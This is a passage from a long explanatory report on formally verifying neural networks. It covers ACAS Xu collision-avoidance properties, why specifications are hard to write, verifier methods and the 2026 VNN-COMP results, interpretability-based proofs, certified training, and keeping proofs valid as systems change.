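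For the same reason, local robustness doesn't require the answer to be right. If a network mistakes a child for a traffic cone in one picture and in every picture close to it, the network is locally robust there. A network that labeled every picture a traffic cone would be locally robust everywhere.

Only a network that gives every picture the same class could be robust, at every picture, to changes of at most 0.05 per pixel. Twenty such changes are enough to turn any picture into any other, so if none of them could change the network's answer, all pictures would get the same class. Researchers therefore require robustness only at chosen inputs, usually examples from the data.

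They also have to choose ε. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early tool for proving facts about networks, tested five arbitrary inputs to one network. The largest safe ε was between 0.025 and 0.05 for two of them and at least 0.1 for the other three.

### Rules for avoiding other aircraft

That network was part of a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes seven inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and both speeds, and gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

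The developers of the aircraft collision avoidance system didn't need a neural network to work out the right advice. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that they modelled encounters mathematically, scored each piece of advice in each situation, and stored the scores in a table covering 120 million situations. The table took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers, so the researchers trained a network to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space.

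The inputs are measurements with known units, so engineers could write requirements as ranges. One of the ten properties in *Reluplex* covers an aircraft flying straight at the drone:

```
if     1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800 feet
       −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06 radians
       relative heading ≥ 3.10 radians
       own speed ≥ 980 feet per second
       other aircraft's speed ≥ 960 feet per second
then   the advice is not "clear of conflict"
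```

A direction near 0 means dead ahead, and a relative heading near π means that the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions. By then the developers had split the job among 45 small networks, and the tool had mixed results on them:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never advise "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is directly ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all |
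| Never score "clear of conflict" worst when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer in the time allowed |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, advise only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the rule was stricter than necessary. The last failure was a real error, because the network disagreed with the table.

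Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked the same ten properties against the tables themselves. The tables satisfied the rule in the last row but broke four of the others in some situations. This is weak evidence for the conflict with earlier proofs that Boniol and colleagues describe, because only one of the four rules had been widely proved for the networks concerned. That rule limits a score, but the version of the tables they checked keeps only the final advice. When a table and a rule disagree, someone has to decide which of them defines safe behaviour, because a proof can't settle that.

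The two papers also disagree about how well networks reproduce the tables. Julian and colleagues reported that their network kept 90–94% of turning advice. Boniol and colleagues compared five networks with the tables and found agreement in only 57–70% of situations that called for a turn and 92–99% of those that did not. Boniol and colleagues describe much larger tables, so the networks may have learned from a different version.

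Boniol and colleagues also shrank each 944 MB table to less than 3 MB without changing any of its advice. Their version drops the scores, which the system needs when several aircraft are nearby. Still, the result suggests that engineers who already have a complete table of right answers may not need a network.

### Learning from examples

Most networks do jobs for which no such list exists. Cordeiro and colleagues write that people traditionally turn to machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for computing one from the other.

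ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, assumes that every software component has a full specification. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) suggest that there may be no such specification for recognising a pedestrian. Developers use a training set instead, but it can contain only some of the situations a car will meet.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing a proper specification in terms of raw inputs is no easier than programming a solution. An exact rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian would itself be a pedestrian detector that a programmer could run.

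The argument is convincing for vision, but it doesn't cover every learned task, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. If a model factors large numbers, the specification is that the factors multiply to give the original number. If it writes mathematical proofs, the specification is that a proof checker accepts them. Neither specification would help anyone write the model.

The successful verification projects had specifications that left competent people little room to disagree. Recognising pedestrians is an odd case by comparison, because most people would agree on whether a clear photograph contains a pedestrian but can't write down how they know. People often disagree even about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

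### Why robustness near known images isn't enough

If nobody can define a pedestrian, perhaps a specification could use many small regions of possible images instead. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the usual approach is to draw a region around each training example and require the network to classify every image in it correctly. If the regions covered every image the network would receive in use, a proof for all of them would show that the network recognised new images correctly.

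Geng and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took a new image of a 1 and found the training image closest to it. Changing each pixel of that training image by at most 0.2 made the network read it as an 8, so the network could be robust only within a distance smaller than 0.2. The new image was further away than that, so a proof of robustness around the training image couldn't cover it.

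The same problem affected the whole collection. Any two images of the same digit differed in at least one pixel by well over 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 competition for neural network verifiers. Geng and colleagues reported that the regions around training images covered 0% of new images.

Part of the trouble is how the distance between images is measured. If someone writes a 1 slightly further to the left, some pixels change from white to black, which is the largest change possible for a pixel. A person sees almost the same digit, but by this measure the two images are as far apart as a 1 and an 8 can be. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) similarly points out that small changes to each pixel often can't describe changes in the weather.

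The network may still classify nearly all new images correctly, as tests can show, but the robustness proofs don't establish that it does.

Geng and colleagues proposed defining the regions by the network's internal activity instead. Each artificial neuron is either on or off for a given image, and images of the same digit tend to share a pattern of on and off neurons. The researchers found such a pattern for the digit 1 and proved that the network classifies every input with that pattern as a 1. The pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Patterns for other digits covered between 71% and 82% of their test images.

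This is a big improvement on 0%, but the pattern comes from the same network that is being verified. The proof shows that a certain internal state always leads to the answer "1", but not that only pictures of a 1 produce that state. When the researchers loosened the pattern to cover 99% of the 1s, eight test images of other digits also matched it. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) develops the method further and combines such patterns with small regions around known images.

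### Partial specifications

Engineers can also specify the part of a job they understand. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest using the fact that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall. A conventional program could reject any "pedestrian" taller than that, or a tool could check the trained model against the rule.

A rule like this catches only false alarms. The network can miss a pedestrian, which is more dangerous, without breaking the rule. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reverses the rule to deal with missed pedestrians. When the network has low confidence, a simple program takes over and treats every object under eight feet as a pedestrian. This makes the car more cautious, but it doesn't help when the network is confidently wrong.

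The same report describes a safety envelope, in which a conventional program handles the safety requirement and the network only improves performance within the program's limits. For example, a car may only need to distinguish objects from empty road to avoid collisions. That is easier to specify than "pedestrian", but a car that follows it strictly may brake for a plastic bag. Engineers would also have to trust the sensors that detect the objects.

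Specifications were incomplete before trained models too, but the seven security rules for the ExpressOS operating system still guarded against most known vulnerabilities. A rule about how tall a pedestrian can be covers much less of what can go wrong on a road.

### Comparing two runs

Some properties compare two answers from a network, so nobody has to say which answer is right. For example, adding snow to a street scene shouldn't change whether the network sees a pedestrian:

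```
for every scene x:   class(addSnow(x)) = class(x)
```

Engineers could also require that a loan decision stay the same when only the applicant's sex changes, or that a compressed network agree with the original. *Reluplex* describes a more general version, called global robustness. It runs two copies of a network on inputs x₁ and x₂ and compares the scores p₁ and p₂ that they give to each possible answer:

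```
for every x₁ and x₂:   if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ,   then   |p₁ − p₂| ≤ ε
```

This avoids the problem with requiring the same class everywhere, because scores can change gradually between a picture of a 1 and a picture of a 7. The researchers managed to prove it only for small networks.

Two-run properties help find inconsistencies, but a network can be consistently wrong. One that never detects a pedestrian would satisfy the snow property, and a compressed network that always agrees with the original repeats its mistakes. The function that adds the snow is often a trained model too, and if its snow is unrealistic, the proof may not apply to real snow.

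### Statistical specifications

A statistical specification allows some wrong answers but limits how often they occur. One method, conformal prediction, has a classifier return a set of possible labels, C(x), instead of a single one. The guarantee has this form:

```
probability that the true label is in C(x)  ≥  0.99
```

In the National Academies' example, the method gives a set of labels for each of three pictures of a fox squirrel. People supply the correct labels for the examples used to set up the method, so no one has to write a definition of a squirrel.

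Returning every label every time would satisfy the guarantee, so the size of the sets also matters. The guarantee also holds only on average. If one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, the sets could leave out the right label for every wheelchair user and still include the right label 99% of the time. Formal verification in the usual sense would cover each of those cases.

The guarantee also depends on future cases resembling the ones used to set it up. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) points out that nobody wants a proof for every possible dataset, since some would have nothing to do with the task. It suggests proving that a model is fair on a given dataset and on all similar ones, but asks how anyone could trust the definition of "similar". A company could check the definition against new data after release, but the model would already be in use.

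### Can anyone specify harm?

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that every specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as harm must be incomplete. The argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let O be the true verdict on a case, and let S be the specification's verdict. Young's claim is

```
I(O; S) < H(O)
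```

H(O) is the uncertainty about the true verdict before anyone consults the specification, and I(O; S) is the amount of uncertainty that the specification removes. Young says that the inequality follows from a standard theorem of information theory whenever H(O) is above zero. That theorem gives only ≤. The exact relation is

```
I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S)
```

where H(O | S) is the uncertainty that remains after consulting the specification. Young's strict inequality holds only if some uncertainty remains, which is the point in dispute. Suppose that half of all cases are harmful, so H(O) is one bit. A specification that always gave the right verdict would remove the whole bit. Young's condition would hold, but the conclusion would be false.

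A better version of the argument starts from disagreement. A specification can use only a description of each case. If reasonable people can read the same full description and reach different verdicts, the description doesn't determine the right verdict, and no rule based on it can either. Young suggests estimating how often this happens by measuring how much people disagree about ethical dilemmas, such as which patients to treat first. Some of that disagreement would come from careless reading, which researchers would have to separate out.

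Young also proposes I(O; S) / H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned, but this measure has a serious flaw. A specification that labeled every harmful case harmless and every harmless case harmful would get a perfect score of 1, because reversing the labels would recover the truth.

Young is probably still right that nobody will write a complete specification of harm. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop of more than 60 researchers, reports that the participants shared no single definition of safety but agreed that harm depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care. An incomplete specification can still rule out particular harms that people agree on.

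### Words and actions

Even local robustness is hard to state for language models. Geng and colleagues ask whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should count as the same. Often they should, but a one-word change can also matter a great deal. A model that gave the same answer to "Can I mix bleach with water?" and "Can I mix bleach with vinegar?" could get someone hurt.

A further problem arises because the model turns words into lists of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a system that stores "yes" and "no" as 0 and 1. To save effort, a verifier usually checks the whole range between 0 and 1, including meaningless values such as 0.97. Similarly, most points in a region around the numbers for a word would match no word.

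*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies a logic for statements about probability and time. A specification in this style might be

```
P ≤ 0.01 ( the text becomes harmful within 50 words )
```

The logic defines the probability and the time limit exactly, but the label "harmful" has to come from outside it. A result based on a list of banned words covers only those words, while one based on another model's labels depends on how that model classifies text. The statement also doesn't cover anything written after the 50th word, and a result for one prompt may not hold for the next.

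Rules about what an agent does are much easier to write than rules about what it says. A rule against deleting database records without permission, for example, is simply

```
for every record r:   if the agent deletes r,
                      then the user had permission to delete r
```

Every term in this rule refers to something in the database, so conventional software can enforce it without judging the agent's reasons or its prose. The workshop's more concrete safety examples are similar: a car never exceeds the speed limit, and a small drone never hits the ceiling. Young would build such limits into hardware, restricting a robot's speed, force and reach regardless of what its software does.

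These rules don't prevent harm from actions an agent is allowed to take. An agent could delete the wrong record from a list it was allowed to edit, or send a customer dangerous advice in an email it was allowed to send. Young's limits on force wouldn't stop that email. A broader rule, such as "never take an action that injures someone", would cover more of these cases, but proving that an agent follows it would require a reliable model of what the agent's actions cause.

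## How large a neural network can be proved to meet a specification?

The size of a network is usually given as its number of parameters, the values learned in training. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between tools for neural network verification. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, and the winning tool proved all 18 properties set for it. The smallest version of the language model GPT-2 has slightly fewer parameters, yet verifiers can't handle the whole model. The difficulty therefore depends partly on the number of parameters and partly on how the proofs work.

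### Bounding and splitting

Most verifiers combine two steps, which a network small enough for paper can show:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
y  = h1 − h2
```

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the specification is y ≥ 0. The units h1 and h2 are ReLUs, the most common kind in these proofs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

The first step bounds each quantity in turn. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. Combining the extremes of h1 and h2 puts y between −1 and 2. This range contains every output the network can produce, but it also contains negative numbers, so it doesn't prove the specification.

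In fact y can never be −1. That would need h1 = 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and h2 = 1, which requires x1 to be 1. Simple intervals include −1 because they ignore the connection between h1 and h2. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such errors "stupid mistakes", but adds that these methods work well in practice. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if the exaggerated range satisfies a property, the real network must satisfy it too.

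Better tools carry formulas forward instead of plain numbers. Here h1 always equals x1 + x2, because the sum is never negative, and h2 never rises above the straight line (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Therefore

```
y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + 3·x2 − 1)/2 ≥ −1/2
```

This is closer, but still not a proof. The second step splits the problem according to the sign of x1 − x2:

```
if x1 ≥ x2:   h2 = x1 − x2,   so y = 2·x2
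if x1 < x2:   h2 = 0,         so y = x1 + x2
```

Neither expression can be negative, so the specification holds.

Only h2 needed splitting, because the first bounds had already shown that h1 passes its input on. If the bounds leave n units undecided, each can be on or off, which allows up to 2ⁿ combinations. The networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu have 300 units each, so if all were undecided there would be up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by recalculating the bounds after every split, which often decides more units or resolves a whole branch. The best tools run many branches in parallel on graphics processors.

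A tool can also split the inputs. If it cut the square of possible inputs above into 10,000 smaller squares, each 0.01 wide, and used plain intervals on each, it would prove y ≥ −0.01, though no finite number of squares would prove y ≥ 0 this way. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so cutting each into a hundred slices would produce ten billion pieces. Tools therefore cut more finely only where they have to. Networks that take images have far too many inputs for this method.

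In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues call a method incomplete if it may fail to prove a true property, as bounding alone did here. Complete methods can settle every case in principle, but they scale badly.

### How hard is the worst case?

*Reluplex* (2017) adapted a standard method for solving linear constraints so that it split a unit only when necessary. The paper also contains a proof that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is NP-complete. Anyone can therefore check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it, but a fast method for finding one whenever it exists would also solve a huge family of other problems with no known fast method.

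One of those problems is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of rules, each of which offers up to three ways to satisfy it. One benchmark in the competition consists of 3-SAT puzzles rewritten as networks. Take the rule "a is true, b is false, or c is true", and write true as 1 and false as 0. A single unit can detect when the rule is broken:

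```
max(0, b − a − c)
```

This unit outputs 1 if b is true and the other two are false, and 0 otherwise. If the network subtracts the outputs of all such units from 1, its own output reaches 1 only when every rule holds. Extra units exclude in-between inputs such as 0.5. A verifier that can tell whether the network's output ever reaches 1 therefore solves the puzzle.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are easier. Four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles in 2026, including some with dozens of variables.

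To argue that particular problems are hard, researchers often relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Arguments that used it to show that verification must take exponential time have lost their support. The proof that verification is NP-complete doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so it stands, and it is still unknown whether any NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

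The refutation doesn't make verifiers faster either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Translating a network into a 3-SAT puzzle can also add so many variables that a faster 3-SAT algorithm would save no time.

### The 2026 competition

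Each case in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 cases in 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The previous year's main track had only 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 a benchmark entered that track if at least half the participants voted for it, so the growth suggests that more tools can handle more kinds of network.

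| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per case | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label | 20 seconds | 418 proved, 662 false |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 116 seconds | 139 proved, 47 false |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 proved, 77 unsettled |
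| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to an image | 100 seconds | 127 proved, 33 false, 40 unsettled |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | About 20 minutes on average | 18 proved |

The original checks on ACAS Xu took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases, and one of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

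The vision transformers have about 1,800 times fewer parameters than VGG16, but they were far harder for the winner to verify. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound tightly than ReLUs. The choice of cases also affects the results. Some of the VGG16 properties allow changes to just one pixel, whereas the transformer benchmark leaves out images that a simple method could already verify. The share of cases solved is therefore not an estimate of how many ordinary images a tool could handle.

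On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported that the property held in all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. Organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they can reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to catch there. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that the property holds in all 200 cases.

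This makes the verifier an important part of the trusted base. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 cases without a single penalty, and two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. AI has evidently made good verifiers much easier to write. But nobody has proved Vibecheck correct, and its clean record in the contest is only evidence from testing. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

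### From image classifiers to language models

Dolcetti and colleagues say recent language models have up to hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16. The difference in the properties to be proved is even greater. Each VGG16 proof covers one photograph, a limited set of changes to it and a single label, but people would like a proof about a chatbot to cover every prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word fragments, which allows roughly 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 pieces. A chatbot also runs its network again for every piece of its reply, and each run depends on the ones before.

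Of the competition's benchmarks, the sentence classifiers come closest to language models. Some of the sentences ask whether the user is talking to a robot, and others ask for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, which a tiny network then classifies. The proofs cover only the tiny network. 61% of the properties turned out to be false, although the designers had trained the networks to resist such changes.

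Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied simplified stand-ins that other researchers use to interpret the layers of real language models. They proved limits on how far a stand-in's output could differ from that of the part of the model it represents, within a region around a sentence and its rewordings. Most of the results concern GPT-2, but the method also worked on the stand-ins for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

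These proofs handle one layer at a time. They can be joined into a proof about the whole model only if every possible output of one layer falls within the region assumed for the next layer's input. Ladner and Althoff couldn't yet show this. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, for example, the region they had used was about five times too small. They could enlarge it, but that would loosen the bounds, and the looseness would carry over into later layers.

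Better verifiers couldn't prove a property that is false. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next word in 21% of the tests. Some of those changes may be reasonable, but they would still violate a requirement that the prediction never change.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. The work on Llama makes that plausible for narrow properties of single layers, but it is much weaker evidence for properties of a whole conversation.

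### Looking for structure that nobody designed

CompCert's developers could prove the compiler's passes correct one at a time because each pass had a specification. Nobody has specified what each layer of a neural network should do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Without a specification for a layer, there is nothing to prove about it that would help verify the next layer.

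Networks don't have a small core either. The program that runs a network may be short, but the property being proved depends on the weights, and a change to almost any of them could break it. Tools can still verify VGG16 because they treat it as one long calculation, so nobody has to understand how it works. Automation also helped the teams behind the larger industrial proofs, but engineers had written the software being verified to follow rules they understood.

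Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which methods a trained network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether this knowledge could make proofs shorter. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest.

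There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. To find a shorter proof, the researchers examined the weights and found that the network attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the one just below it, then copies whichever number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. These findings let them check only lists with at most three different values and assume the worst case for the rest.

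| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's main parts and ignore order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than the first and gives up less than five percentage points. It also scales much better to longer lists. Adding a fifth number to the list would multiply the inputs the first proof has to try by 64, but would make the second proof only about 1.6 times as long.

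The third proof loses much more because the explanation is only approximately right. The network's weights contain small irregularities that the researchers couldn't explain, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the most harmful way. Suppose there are 100 errors of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they will usually add up to about 0.1, but the proof must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle. A larger network would have many more parts where they could build up.

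These theorems also guarantee less than the ones about VGG16 or ACAS Xu. They put a lower limit on average accuracy, so the network can still give some wrong answers, and the theorems don't identify which inputs cause them. That might be acceptable for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, but an attacker could look for those inputs.

Later work has extended the idea to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies it to networks that learned to combine rearrangements of four or five objects, and finds that a better explanation gives both shorter proofs and higher guaranteed accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains part of an arithmetic network that earlier researchers had left unexplained. The learned methods are easier to recognise in these tasks because they all have exact right answers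 and a mathematical structure that researchers already knew, whereas nobody has a similar description of how to write a helpful email.

Other researchers reverse the approach and use verifiers to check explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for small parts of a network that provably account for a behaviour throughout a region of inputs, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out what it would take to do something similar for language models as large as GPT-2. Such a proof could show that an explanation holds beyond the examples tested, but the behaviour being explained could still be harmful.

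### Training networks that are easier to verify

The seL4 team designed its kernel to be easier to prove correct, and researchers can similarly train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the training program calculates bounds for a whole region around each example and adjusts the weights to improve the worst result in that region. This also leaves fewer units undecided, so the verifier has fewer to split.

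Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. A tool called Relusplitter, for example, rewrites a network without changing the function it computes. The new version has more undecided units, which make the same property harder to prove.

Certified training makes networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these photographs correctly. When the guarantee covered changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, one certified network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove both correctness and robustness for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, which are still small, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Users of these networks would have to accept more wrong answers in exchange for a proof, whereas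 CompCert's users accept somewhat slower programs.

Ladner and Althoff tried similar training on a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2. It cut the proved limit on the mismatch by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee for only two or three of the stand-in's 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2, which they hadn't retrained. Retraining a whole language model this way would take far more computation, and any later change to its weights could invalidate the proof.

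Making a network larger can improve its accuracy but make proofs harder. A wider version of the first CIFAR-10 network classified 85.4% of the images correctly, slightly more than the original, but the verifier proved the property for only 60.3% of the images, down from 66.0%. With 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of them, compared with 6.6% for the original. The wider network may well be the more robust of the two. If the property held in all the unsettled cases, it would hold for 74.6% of the images with the wider network and 72.6% with the original.

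## What happens to a proof when the system changes?

A proof covers one version of a system, and developers keep changing the system. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that this would defeat formal verification. They wrote that a researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it then stayed the same, but that real programs need maintenance, and each new version could be as hard to verify as the first. Altering a single line can ruin a program in ways nobody predicts, and the specifications of real systems change daily or even hourly.

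De Millo and colleagues also argued that people could never come to trust proofs about programs the way they come to trust mathematical proofs. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it and use it in their own work, which is also how they find mistakes. In 1879, Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and another mathematician found the flaw eleven years later. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification that nobody would ever read. The verification would be no use for any other program, so no community of readers could form around it.

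The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979) that a "general election" can't decide whether a theorem is correct. In the same set of letters, W. D. Maurer compared verifiers with compilers. Nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, because people trust the compiler.

Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, pointed out that a proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why. A computer can do the certifying and leave the explaining to people. By then, a proof assistant had checked a proof of the four-colour theorem. Machine checking answers much of the argument about readers, but someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what users want. Maurer accepted that this step can't be formal.

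### What changes cost the seL4 team

Maurer also disagreed about modified programs. Most subroutines would stay the same and so would their proofs, so the change to the proof should be larger than the change to the program, "but not that much bigger". The seL4 team's figures from 2009 allow a test:

| Change to the kernel | Size of the change | Re-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Low, roughly in proportion |
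| A call that combines several existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code changed, 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About one person-year |

Adding reply capabilities took a lot of proof work for the size of the change. A capability is a token that gives a program the right to do something. The kernel creates a reply capability when a program receives a message, and the program can use it only once, to answer. Before, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions, and many proofs relied on those conditions. Now the conditions had to hold in many more places. In some places they didn't, so the engineers had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

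The team estimated that this work took 17% of the original proof effort, more than three times the share of the code that changed. Maurer was therefore too optimistic about changes that affect the whole system. But De Millo and colleagues were more wrong, since none of these changes took nearly as much effort as the original proof.

The team has kept the proofs up to date ever since. *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) reports that the proofs grew from 200,000 lines for one processor architecture to a million lines for three. The security proofs are about the abstract specification, so they survive many optimisations of the C code. A server automatically rechecks the proofs when code or proofs change, and records which proof version applies to which kernel version. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified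 code since 2009, so the team also has one less reason to change the code.

On the seL4 mailing list in 2015, Gerwin Klein described maintaining the proofs as significant but sustainable work, and called predicting the effort "a bit of a black art". Large features can wait years for a proof. In 2017, Klein and colleagues listed real-time scheduling among the kernel's recent additions. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the company Proofcraft finished proving functional correctness for the version with this feature in 2026, so far only on RISC-V processors. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* shows that part of the work depended on a gift from a member company.

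Until the proof was finished, anyone who needed the feature had to run an unverified version of the kernel. A 2026 release fixed bugs in unverified versions and in code the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported some of these bugs.

In 2011, researchers calculated a reliable upper limit on how long the seL4 kernel can take to respond. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, explains that the analysis became unusable around 2017 because nobody maintained the tool it depended on and the researchers had no processor timing data they could trust. Researchers are now rebuilding it on RISC-V. A result can therefore become useless even if nobody finds a mistake in it, and the rest of the seL4 proofs have lasted partly because people kept working on them.

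### Proofs that fail after unrelated edits

Engineers wrote out most of the steps of the seL4 proofs. Dafny relies on an automatic solver to find a proof, and the solver may fail to find it again after an edit. Donaldson recounts that Amazon's engineers have seen verified Dafny code stop verifying after small, seemingly unrelated changes. Even renaming a variable or reordering some assertions can make this kind of solver fail.

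The trouble often comes from rules that apply to infinitely many values, such as

```
for every x:   f(x) < f(x + 1)
```

A solver can't try every x, so it typically applies the rule to terms that already appear in the problem. If f(0) appears, it adds f(0) < f(1). Now f(1) appears too, so it can add f(1) < f(2), and so on forever. Three steps are enough to prove f(0) < f(3), but a real problem contains many such rules, and the solver uses rules of thumb to choose between them. The names and order of the formulas can affect its choices, so a harmless edit can lead it through useless steps until time runs out.

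The program is still correct when this happens, but its developers no longer have a proof, and they can learn little from the failure about what to change. Amazon has published advice on structuring Dafny code to reduce the risk.

### Retraining a network

Retraining replaces the numbers that a proof about a network depends on. Take the small network proved earlier to satisfy y ≥ 0 for inputs between 0 and 1, and give it one adjustable weight, w:

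```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, w·x1 − x2)
y  = h1 − h2
```

The proof now has these two cases:

```
if w·x1 ≥ x2:   y = (1 − w)·x1 + 2·x2
if w·x1 < x2:   y = x1 + x2
```

When w is 1, this is the earlier proof. If retraining lowers w to 0.9, the same two cases still prove the specification. If it raises w to 1.1, the inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give −0.1, so the specification no longer holds. The two changes are equally small, and someone has to rerun the verifier to find out whether the specification still holds.

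The verifier may be able to reuse the old proof's split into cases instead of starting again. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), by Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, describes IVAN, a tool that saves the splits from the old proof, drops those that helped little, and starts the new proof from the rest. On average, IVAN was 3.8 times as fast as starting again for updated versions of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and 2.4 times as fast for updated image classifiers. FANC, an earlier tool from the same group, reuses regions that the verifier calculated for a network's middle layers, and was up to 4.1 times as fast.

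On IVAN's averages, checking an updated network still took about 26% or 42% as long as a fresh proof. That is computer time, whereas the seL4 team spent years of skilled work on its changes. For a network small enough to verify at all, retraining is more of a nuisance than a barrier. The savings depend on the update being small, such as rounding the weights to a shorter number format. Training again from scratch can produce completely different weights, so the old splits would probably help much less.

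### Other changes to a deployed model

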